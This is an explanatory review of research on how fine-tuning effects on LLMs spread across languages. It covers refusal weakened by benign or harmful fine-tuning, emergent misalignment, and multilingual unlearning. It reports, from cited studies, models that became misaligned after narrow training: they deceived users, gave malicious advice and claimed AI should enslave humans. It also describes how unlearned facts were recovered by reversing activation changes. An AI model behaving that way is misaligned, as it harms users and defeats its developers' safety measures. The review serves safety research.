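If a model refuses English and Korean requests through the same mechanism, English training that damages the mechanism should weaken refusal in Korean too. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the same idea through repair, using English examples to restore refusal in 12 languages. Experiments that weaken refusal suit released models, because outside researchers rarely know which languages the developer used to teach refusal but do know which language they used for their own fine-tuning.

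According to the earlier formula for a small training step, fine-tuning weakens refusal in Korean if the weight changes that help with the new examples make the model, on balance, less likely to refuse in Korean. When the examples are unrelated to safety, nobody has chosen them to strengthen or weaken refusal, and their effect on it could differ between languages.

Weakened safety that spreads across languages is weaker evidence for a shared concept than improved safety that does so. English refusal training works in Korean only if every step from reading the Korean request to declining it works. Training can break refusal in both languages by disrupting one step that both depend on, and that step may have nothing to do with recognising harm. For example, a model that no longer opened its replies with an apology might comply more in every language, even if it recognised harm separately in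 each.

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* that training a model on harmful text in one language weakened refusal in many. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that one small set of neurons is linked to refusal in several languages. Training on harmless text can also weaken refusal, but much less predictably.

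### Harmless training data in nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 ordinary English requests with answers. They checked that none concerned safety, then had the set translated into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They fine-tuned two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 on one language at a time, with three random seeds per language. The models had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

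They then measured compliance rates on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language used for training. Native speakers reviewed the translated requests and rewrote the inaccurate ones. The table gives compliance rates for the smaller model in each family after training in three of the languages.

| Model | Training language | English requests, before | English requests, after | Requests in training language, before | Requests in training language, after |
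|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2% | 65.5% | 30.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5% | 38.4% | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2% | 69.8% | 83.2% | 69.8% |
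| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 4.8% |

Gemma 3 1B is the clearest case of fine-tuning in one language weakening safety in another. Fine-tuning on a thousand harmless Hindi examples raised its compliance with harmful English requests by 46.6 percentage points, while fine-tuning on the English originals raised it by 35.3. Its compliance with harmless requests barely changed, so the model had become less selective, not just more likely to answer any request.

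The transfer ratio can measure damage as well as improvement. With English as the target language, it is 46.6 / 35.3, or about 1.32, for Hindi and 1.18 for Portuguese. But these ratios depend heavily on the training settings. When Hawkins and colleagues reduced the strength of the adapters, the Hindi ratio fell to 1.05 and the Portuguese ratio to 0.47. For Llama 3.2 1B the ratios are around 4, mostly because training in English had little effect on that model.

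Oddly, Hindi training made the Llama model more compliant in English but less compliant in Hindi. With the weaker adapters, its compliance in Hindi rose slightly, from 23.0% to 25.3%, so the direction of the change depended on how hard the researchers trained it.

Qwen3 0.6B appears to have become safer, but it also became less willing to answer harmless requests, and Hawkins and colleagues suspect that training damaged the model generally. Its 4.8% compliance rate in Hindi may therefore reflect that damage rather than improved safety.

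The study's most striking figure, a fourfold rise in compliance, comes from Gemma 3 4B trained and tested in Portuguese, so it isn't evidence of transfer between languages. Training Gemma in other languages generally lowered its compliance in English. By contrast, every training language raised Llama 3.2 3B's compliance in English, but only English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish training raised compliance in the training language itself. Danish training, for example, raised compliance in English but not in Danish.

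A mechanism shared by all languages can't explain this pattern alone, because it should weaken safety in the training language at least as much as in English. Something specific to each language must also add to the damage or offset it. One possible factor is how well the model handles each language. The models usually started with lower compliance outside English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the increases may come from the models getting better at those languages. Qwen3 8B showed a similar effect in Swahili and Javanese after distillation, giving fewer unintelligible replies and more harmful ones.

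Hawkins and colleagues also conclude that training in other languages amplifies the effects of English training. In two thirds of cases, compliance in the training language rose by a larger factor than English compliance did after English training. But the same percentage-point rise produces a larger factor when the starting rate is low. In Gemma 3 1B, Hindi compliance rose 2.5-fold after Hindi training and English compliance rose 2.2-fold after English training, even though the Hindi rise was smaller in percentage points (25.4 against 35.3).

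The amount of text available in a language explains little of the variation. In the smallest Llama and Gemma models, compliance in the training language rose by a larger factor for languages with more resources on the web (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70). The other four models showed no significant correlation, and no model showed one when tested in English. With 12 correlations over the same nine languages, one of the two significant results could be due to chance. Translation quality matters mainly for Irish, where reviewers found 17% of the sampled training examples inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

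General ability doesn't explain the variation either. Scores on a short multiple-choice knowledge test rose along with harmful compliance in some models and fell in others. A developer who checks only that a fine-tuned model still works well could therefore miss a large change in safety.

Larger models seem to have the same problem, although Hawkins and colleagues tested only English and Hindi training in them. Llama 3.1 8B became more compliant in English, especially after English training, while Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters became less compliant. The researchers tested each model only in English and the language it was fine-tuned in, so their evidence of spread between languages is limited to spread into English. It doesn't show whether, for example, Portuguese training weakens refusal in Hindi in these models.

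### How a small internal shift can change refusal

One would expect the models whose activations changed most to show the largest changes in behaviour. Hawkins and colleagues found nearly the reverse. At a layer about 80% of the way through each model, they computed a refusal direction r from 44 harmful and 44 harmless requests, before and after fine-tuning, and measured how far it had moved:

drift = r_after − r_before

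Training in English produced the largest drift in five of the six models, but it often changed their compliance rates the least. In both Llama models, compliance increased most when drift was smallest, while in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small drifts were accompanied by more refusal.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that a small change leaves a model uncertain, and that some architectures then default to complying and others to refusing. This describes the pattern but doesn't explain where the defaults come from. A simpler possibility is that drift doesn't capture the kind of change that matters most.

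Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model scores each request along its refusal direction and refuses when the score is above 2. Harmful requests score 4 on average and harmless ones 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Four changes would have these effects:

| Change after fine-tuning | Length of drift | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98% | 2% |
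| All scores fall by 1.5 | 0 | 69% | 0% |
| All scores rise by 1.5 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| Harmful activations move 5 units at right angles to the refusal direction | 5 | 98% | 2% |

If fine-tuning moves all the activations by the same amount, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages stays the same, so the drift is zero even though the model may now comply or refuse too much. A large drift at right angles to the refusal direction has no effect on refusal. English training could plausibly cause that kind of drift by changing how the model represents English wording in general.

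This is only a possible explanation, and one could check it by tracking the two averages separately along the original refusal direction. The observed pattern is also tentative, because each model had only nine training languages and the researchers measured distances after compressing the drifts to two dimensions, which kept 65% to 78% of the variation.

### When narrow training makes a model behave badly in general

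Fine-tuning can damage more than refusal. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to coding. It gave malicious advice, deceived users and sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

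Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, give a stricter definition of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning must cause an increase in bad behaviour, and both the prompts and the content of the bad answers must fall outside the subject of the training data. The increase must also reflect a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. By this definition, a model trained on bad medical advice in English that then gives bad medical advice in Hindi shows ordinary cross-lingual transfer. If it also starts giving malicious marriage advice in Hindi, emergent misalignment has transferred too.

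Emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) induced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 14B. The model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its behaviour on the harmful questions in StrongREJECT was largely unaffected. So if languages share a mechanism for emergent misalignment, it need not be the one they share for refusal.

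### From English to seven other languages

Da Matta, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, studied whether this misbehaviour spreads across languages. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya, Cohere's family of multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on English datasets of what they call insecure text. They then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba.

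Emergent misalignment appeared in all of them, to different degrees. The researchers also found what appears to be a shared misalignment direction inside the network, and transfer was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with it. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), an overview of projects using the models, reports more cautiously that some directions linked to misalignment may generalise between languages, and that transfer varies significantly between language pairs.

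The effect in Hausa and Yoruba is the most interesting part, because refusal is much weaker in low-resource languages. If English training can change a model's general conduct in Yoruba, the model must use whatever that training changed when it processes Yoruba.

The link between overlap and transfer is harder to interpret. With eight languages, even a correlation of 0.7 would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. Hindi, Urdu and Marathi are also related, so they aren't three independent cases. Portuguese has far more text on the web than Hausa or Yoruba, and more text could increase both overlap and transfer, as it could in the experiments on toxicity in mGPT.

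The paper's subtitle attributes the spread to "shared multilingual circuits". A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a computation. Finding a common direction doesn't identify a shared circuit, because two languages could use different components that write to the same direction.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) searches for shared components, but in models trained on different harmful datasets rather than different languages. The researchers first estimated a misalignment direction for each model. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time (a unit that moves information between word positions) from the fine-tuned model into the original to see how much that head contributed to the direction. They identified three locations that the fine-tuned models shared, and activations at those locations were partly interchangeable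 across models. Repeating the procedure with English and Yoruba prompts in a single fine-tuned model would be a good test of whether the two languages share a circuit.

Misbehaviour is also hard to measure in a language that the model handles badly. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, which also used Tiny Aya, gave the model harmful requests that mixed two languages, before any fine-tuning. A judge that could only label replies safe or unsafe would have called 96% of them safe, but the model refused only 66% of the requests. Most of the other supposedly safe replies were confused, for example because the model treated the request as a translation exercise. A low rate of misaligned answers in Yoruba could likewise mean either that misalignment didn't spread or that the model couldn't express it coherently.

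Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of bad behaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways. The same could be true of one model in two languages. If so, equal overall rates in the two languages would be weak evidence of a common cause.

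### How general is emergent misalignment?

Many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each open model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both random seeds. Three others did so with one seed.

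This evidence suggests that a model the size of Tiny Aya would be unlikely to show the effect. The training data probably explains the discrepancy. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters after training on harmful text, such as bad medical advice. Qwen 32B gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time after training on such datasets, while the coding version of the model did so 6% of the time after training on insecure code. The Tiny Aya researchers also used text. Size may still matter, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect correlated even more strongly with size when they used medical data.

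The effect also tends to appear late in training. When misalignment appeared, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop early and keep an average of 93% of what the model had learned. They conclude that misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has mostly mastered the task. This complicates comparisons between source languages. If a model learns a task faster from English examples than from Hausa ones, the same number of steps would overtrain it more in English, making English look more dangerous.

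Differences in answer length can also mislead researchers. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice until it became misaligned, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

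Length therefore explains the quick recovery better than it explains the misalignment itself, which the researchers did reproduce. Length is especially likely to confound multilingual experiments, because translations of the same answer can differ greatly in token count. An experiment that compares English and Telugu training data could partly be comparing short and long answers.

Researchers disagree about whether there is one general misalignment direction that different languages could share. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on the same linear representation of misalignment, which researchers can use to control the behaviour.

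Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment directions are shared only among similar datasets. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and risky financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Format seems to be part of the reason, because training produced about half as much misalignment on average when the researchers presented the same content as code instead of advice.

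Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, likewise argue that the effects of harmful examples spread unevenly, depending on how the dataset is structured and how difficult its tasks are.

Li, Dai and colleagues could also predict where misalignment would spread before they trained anything. They took the average activation of the original model on the training prompts, c, and calculated each test prompt's distance from it:

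d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c)

where h(x) is the original model's activation on prompt x. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model behaved on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

This suggests another explanation for the Tiny Aya result. If the model represents a Portuguese question much like its English translation, the question is about as close to the English training data as the translation is, and the model should misbehave on it about as much. A Yoruba question that the model represents less accurately would be further from that data and get fewer bad answers. Misalignment would then spread unevenly across languages, as the researchers observed, even if the languages shared only representations of the questions and not a general concept of misbehaviour.

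Removing the misalignment direction computed from English answers could distinguish the two explanations. If the model uses the same direction in both languages, this should stop the misbehaviour in Yoruba, including on questions far from the training data.

Any such experiment also needs a control model trained on harmless answers to the same prompts. Domingues and colleagues built these controls for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no emergent misalignment in them. The check is still worth repeating in every language tested, because Hawkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples more than doubled Gemma 3 1B's compliance with harmful requests.

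## Do facts learned or forgotten in one language change in the others?

Refusal and emergent misalignment are general tendencies, so many different changes inside a model could spread them between languages. A fact is more specific. If a model learns from English text that a certain novelist comes from Kuwait City, it has to use that stored fact to say in Turkish where the novelist comes from. A change in its tone or willingness to comply wouldn't help. Asking in Turkish therefore tests whether the model stored the fact once or separately for each language.

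Transfer between languages is hard to test with real facts because most of them appear in pretraining text in many languages. A model that can answer in Persian where Einstein died may have learned it from Persian text. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts, or by removing real ones from the text in one language.

### Teaching invented facts

TOFU, a widely used test, consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated it into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each on a single language, then asked each copy the questions in all five languages. A classifier scored how closely each answer matched the meaning of the correct one, from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores after English training. The last column shows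 how much Qwen's score rose when it was told to answer in English.

| Language of the question | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B, rise when told to answer in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 93 | – |
| German | 86 | 11 | +61 |
| Russian | 47 | 15 | +30 |
| Turkish | 31 | 10 | +27 |
| Chinese | 12 | 14 | +29 |

Qwen could evidently retrieve the facts when asked in German, because it often answered correctly when it could reply in English. Its main problem was writing the answer in German, so its ordinary answers make it seem to have learned the facts for English only. Barua and colleagues' model had similar trouble writing out mathematics in Telugu.

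Gemma's results vary widely by language and by direction of transfer. It scored 62 in German after learning the facts in Russian, but only 27 in Russian after learning them in German. After Chinese training it scored 47 in Russian and 14 in English, which neither alphabet nor language family explains. These figures come from a single run with questions about only two authors, so the exact numbers may not hold for others. Qwen's low scores are more reliable because it also scored only 8 to 17 outside English on the other 198 authors.

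### Removing real facts from one language

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, used real facts and a small model with 572 million parameters. They took a version pretrained on English and continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 facts. They then tested the model in Persian with five possible answers per fact. The wrong answers were close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

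| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| All sentences about the subjects removed | 32.4% |
| Only sentences containing both subject and answer removed | 40.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, all facts kept | 47.2% |

The last row shows that having less text wasn't the problem. The score of 40.0% suggests that the model can infer a fact from nearby sentences, so removing the fact but leaving those sentences would make transfer look stronger than it is.

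If the starting score is 26.0 and the score after training in the target language is 46.6, the transfer ratio is (32.4 − 26.0) / (46.6 − 26.0), or about 0.31. This estimate is rough because, with 500 questions, chance alone could move each score by about four percentage points. Other evidence also suggests some transfer. Without the Persian facts, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. For the model with no Persian training, the figures were nearly equal, at 27.5% and 24.1%.

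Transfer was stronger for subjects that appear often in the English text. Among facts the model got right in English, its Persian accuracy was close to the starting level when the subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times, and 46% to 51% when it appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. Oji and colleagues also report less transfer for Persian-related facts (25.0%) than for general ones (41.5%). But the model got only about 24 of the Persian-related facts right in English, so the 25.0% is about six correct answers.

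Removing every mention of a person also removes the Persian spelling of their name, so the model may have known the fact but not recognised whom the question was about. When Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, accuracy fell to 28.0%. This doesn't rule out a failure to recognise the name, because a neutral sentence doesn't tell the model that the Persian and English names belong to the same person. The experiment shows that the model has difficulty recalling English facts when asked in Persian, but not that it stores Persian facts separately.

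Models can also store facts from ordinary pretraining but fail to recall them in another language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tests models on ECLeKTic, a set of questions about facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Prompting the models to draw on other languages before answering improved knowledge transfer by up to 21%. This involved no weight changes or outside lookup, so the models must already have stored the facts they recovered. A similar failure to recall stored facts may be why the English-tuned LLaMA 2 made up the rules of American sports when asked in other languages.

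### What it means to unlearn a fact

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A company might need to do this when someone has a legal right to have their personal information erased. The most reliable method is to train the model again without the data, but this is expensive, so researchers usually fine-tune the existing model instead.

They divide the data into a forget set F and a retain set R, which contains similar facts that the model should keep. A simple method called gradient difference minimises

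−L(F) + L(R)

where L is the ordinary training error. Minimising this makes the correct answers in F less likely and keeps those in R likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes the answers in F less likely, but it pushes less hard as they become improbable. Xiang and colleagues mainly used DPO, with "I don't know" as the better answer and the true fact as the worse one.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

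Two studies from January 2026 used translated versions of TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, and reached opposite conclusions. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) concluded that languages share a representation of facts, so forgetting can spread from one language to others. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) concluded that forgetting mostly stays in the language of the unlearning examples.

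| | Lizzo and Heck | Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
| Languages | Five, with Hindi and Chinese also in Latin letters | Ten |
| Languages in which the model learned the facts | Not stated | All ten |
| Authors to forget | 20 | 2 |
| Methods | Seven, mainly one called UNLEARN | Two forms of gradient difference, and NPO |
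| Score | Pass or fail | Probability of the correct answer |

Lizzo and Heck test unlearning with the truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a correct one. They compare the model's ratios after unlearning with those of a model that never learned the facts. Unlearning passes if a statistical test finds no clear difference (p above 0.1).

UNLEARN finds the weight changes that encode a set of facts and subtracts those changes from the model. Across Llama 3, Mixtral and Aya 23, forgetting spread between English, Spanish and Italian in 17 of 18 cases. In the two models tested on Hindi, it never spread in either direction between these languages and Hindi written in its own script. Forgetting in English did spread to Hindi written in Latin letters, so script seems to matter.

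The other six methods rarely passed in a new language, but in these three models they also failed when both the unlearning and the test were in English. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about transfer, although Lizzo and Heck interpret them as a failure to forget across languages. A model can also fail the test because it is broken. Gradient ascent, which only raises the error on the forget set, reduced the models' general ability to zero. These models failed because a broken model doesn't behave like one that never learned the facts.

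Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues instead measured the average probability per token of the correct answer a to a question q:

P(a | q)^(1/|a|)

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer. The table gives the results of unlearning in English for six of their ten languages. The gradient difference method shown here also penalises drift from the original model.

| Language tested | Before unlearning | After gradient difference | After NPO | Model never taught the facts |
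|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| French | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Korean | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Farsi | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Hindi | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Averaged over the nine languages other than English, gradient difference moved the model 61% of the way from its original probability to that of the model never taught the facts, while NPO moved it only 16%. The description "mostly confined to one language" therefore fits the NPO results but not the gradient difference results. In French, gradient difference removed nearly all knowledge of the facts, even though the model had also learned them from French examples. General damage to the model explains only a small part of this loss, because the probability of French answers in the retain set fell much less, from 0.97 to 0.79.

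Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues describe the spread as largely independent of the method, because the patterns across languages correlate at 0.77 to 0.92 between methods. But a correlation doesn't measure the overall amount of spread. If one method spread forgetting exactly half as much as another in every language, the correlation would still be 1.

Per-token probabilities can also make a large change look small. For a 20-token answer, a fall from 0.96 to 0.68 per token reduces the probability of the whole answer from about 44% to 0.05%. But the probability score alone can't show which facts remain available, because the model could still state the same fact in different words. After unlearning in English with ordinary gradient difference, the model named one author's literary prize correctly in French but gave the wrong birthplace.

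The two studies' results therefore conflict much less than their conclusions do. Both found that forgetting in English spread strongly to western European languages and weakly to Hindi. Lizzo and Heck emphasise the spread, while Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues emphasise the knowledge that remained.

Neither study fully explains which languages are affected. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, forgetting spread more between languages with similar grammar, but the correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 explain only 12% to 16% of the variation. Korean grammar is very different from English grammar, yet forgetting in English affected Korean more than it affected Russian.

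The same researchers also trained the model to answer "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions that invited national stereotypes. Training in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This fits the idea that general behaviours spread across languages more easily than specific facts, although the model may only have learned to choose "Unknown" more often.

### Forgetting by script and language family

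Xiang and colleagues got clearer evidence by teaching the facts in only one language. The table shows how unlearning in English affected facts that Qwen had learned in other languages. The score and both falls come from questions asked in the language in which Qwen learned the facts.

| Facts learned in | Score before | Fall after unlearning in English | Fall after unlearning in that language | Transfer ratio |
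|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 99 | 55 | 95 | 0.58 |
| German | 90 | 41 | 86 | 0.48 |
| Russian | 95 | 10 | 90 | 0.11 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | 77 | 0.00 |

Forgetting spread far more to German and Turkish, the two languages that use the Latin alphabet. Xiang and colleagues conclude that language family matters too, and that transfer is strongest when languages share both family and script, as English and German do. The evidence that family matters is weaker. Turkish is unrelated to English but had a slightly higher ratio than German, and the ten-point fall in Russian is only just distinguishable from the result in Chinese.

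Transfer was weaker in the other direction. Unlearning in German or Turkish lowered the score on facts learned in English by 16 or 17 points, compared with 90 for unlearning in English.

In Gemma, forgetting transferred more easily between scripts. Unlearning in English with DPO lowered the score on facts learned in Chinese by 42 points out of 91. Gradient ascent in English lowered it by 79 points, about twice as much as gradient ascent in Chinese did. That odd result comes from a single run and looks more like general damage or unstable training than transfer between languages.

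Unlearning in several languages can work much better than unlearning in English alone. When Qwen had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning in English lowered the German score by 45 points and the Turkish score by 49. Unlearning in English, Chinese and Russian together lowered them by 84 and 75 points, with no German or Turkish examples. Extra training may explain some of this difference.

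Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and Koehn, which found that falsehoods introduced in one language can spread to others and that unlearning in English doesn't fully remove them.

### Stored once, but reachable from only some languages

To answer a factual question, a model has to interpret the question, find the fact and express it in the right language. If the first or last step fails, the model can still contain the fact without giving it in an answer. Similarly, a model can recognise that a request is harmful but fail to refuse it.

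The neurons described earlier show how this could happen. Suppose one neuron stores the novelist's birthplace in its value vector v and contributes v only when k · h is above 2, where k is its key vector and h is the model's vector for the question. If k · h is 4 for the English question, 3 for the German one and 1 for the Turkish one, the model has stored the birthplace once, but only the English and German questions retrieve it. If v promotes the English name of the city more than the German name, the model may still fail to answer in German. Telling it to answer in English would fix the failure in German but not the one in Turkish. Real models spread facts over many neurons, but the same kinds of failure can occur.

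Now suppose that unlearning lowers k · h by 3 for every question about this author. The neuron no longer responds in any language, so the fact seems to be gone. But v hasn't changed, and adding the 3 back would restore the answer in English and German.

Xiang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of suppression. Unlearning changed Qwen's activations mainly in the later layers, and the similarity between languages in the early and middle layers stayed almost the same. They then applied unlearning to facts about a different group of authors and calculated the average change in activations on English questions about that group. Reversing this change in the model from the first round of unlearning recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. It also recovered some of the facts in the other languages.

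These percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the reversal using the forgotten facts. The reversal might also just stop the model from saying "I don't know", which DPO had taught it to prefer. But Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, which don't teach that answer.

Lizzo and Heck's experiments on weights also suggest that languages share stored facts. Removing the part of the weight changes shared by all the languages made the model forget the facts in every language, while removing the part specific to one language made it forget them mostly in that language. If each language had a separate and complete copy of the facts, those copies would have survived the first removal. One shared copy, with a different route to it from each language, would explain both results. But the shared part may also contain the names of the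 authors whom the facts describe, and losing those names would also stop the model from answering in every language.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, an October follow-up by Lizzo and Heck (2026), distinguishes between a fact that a model appears to have forgotten on one test and a fact that nobody can recover from it. Asking in another language is one way to tell the difference. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed their test of forgetting in English but failed it in Hindi. Passing in every language still wouldn't prove that the fact was gone, since Xiang and colleagues recovered facts by changing activations. Both teams caution that invented facts taught by fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining, which include most of the personal information people would want a model to forget.

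## What can be inferred from transfer, and from its failure?

If refusal training in English makes a model refuse harmful requests in Korean, the model must also use some of the changed weights for Korean, but those weights may or may not carry a shared concept of harm. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for thinking that they do. If pretrained models already represented concepts independently of language, that would explain why safety training in English carries over to other languages.

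Several other explanations predict the same transfer, however. The argument is only as good as the experiments that could rule them out.

### Explanations that need no common concept of harm

Refusals may rise in the target language because the model has learned to refuse more of everything. After Neuwinger and colleagues' refusal training, Olmo 3 refused far more requests, both harmful and harmless. To test for this, researchers need harmless requests in the target language. Everyday ones aren't enough, because a model that reacts to a few alarming words would still answer them. A harder test uses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like those in XSTest, checked by native speakers. If the model refuses more harmful Korean requests but no more Korean lookalikes, a general tendency to refuse can't explain the increase.

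Or the model might detect harm separately in each language, with the languages sharing only a late step that begins a refusal. English training that strengthened this step would increase Korean refusals of harmful requests but not of harmless lookalikes, so lookalikes wouldn't reveal this. Researchers could test for it by training only the middle layers of one copy of the model on the English examples and only the late layers of another, then comparing the two copies in Korean.

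*Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) describes a similar experiment on reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili. With plenty of training data in each language, the average gap between reasoning in the user's language and reasoning in English was 1.9% to 3.5%, much smaller than the one Barua and colleagues found. Replacing the other copies' middle layers with those of the English copy closed most of this gap, and the copies still reasoned in their own languages. The English copy had therefore learned something in its middle layers that was useful in other languages, which counts against sharing only near the output, though refusal could work differently.

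Earlier safety training is harder to rule out, because the English examples may only strengthen or repair a connection that the developer had already trained, as may have happened with the RefusEU models. The direct control is still to take a base model that rarely refuses and train it on English alone.

An easier control would use a topic that no developer teaches models to refuse. Researchers could train a model in English to decline questions about sailing but answer questions about rowing, then ask about both in Korean. Earlier safety training wouldn't have prepared the model for this rule in any language, and a general tendency to refuse would affect both topics. If the model declined the Korean questions about sailing and answered those about rowing, it would have to be using something common to sailing in both languages. Harm is a much looser category than sailing, so this would show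 that refusal can transfer between languages through a shared concept, but not that it does so through the concept of harm.

### Does the model work through English?

A model might also convert a Korean request into something like English before classifying it as harmful or harmless. English safety training would then apply to the Korean request too.

Researchers have argued about this since *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. The study used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When the model translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower". In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no language stood out in the first 40, English dominated the next 30, and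 Chinese dominated only the last ten.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on much more English. They didn't conclude that the model translates into English, because the logit lens detects only the part of a vector that affects the choice of the next token, and that part was small through most of the network.

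Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, defend a stronger claim. They had four newer models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. In Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya 23 35B and 71% in Gemma 2 27B. These were mostly nouns and verbs, and in Aya and Llama 3.1 the small grammatical words rarely appeared in English. They also steered the models toward topics by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than those computed from sentences in the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the models used a universal space, all the vectors would work about equally well.

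That argument has a weakness. If a model represents English more sharply than Dutch, English sentences will give a less noisy estimate of the same vector. Ivanova's refusal direction for Bashkir may have failed for a similar reason.

The apparent working language also depends on the training data. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) reports that the middle layers of LLM-jp, a model centred on Japanese, decode mainly to Japanese. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), the middle-to-upper layers decoded mostly to English in Llama 2 but to a mixture of languages in BLOOM.

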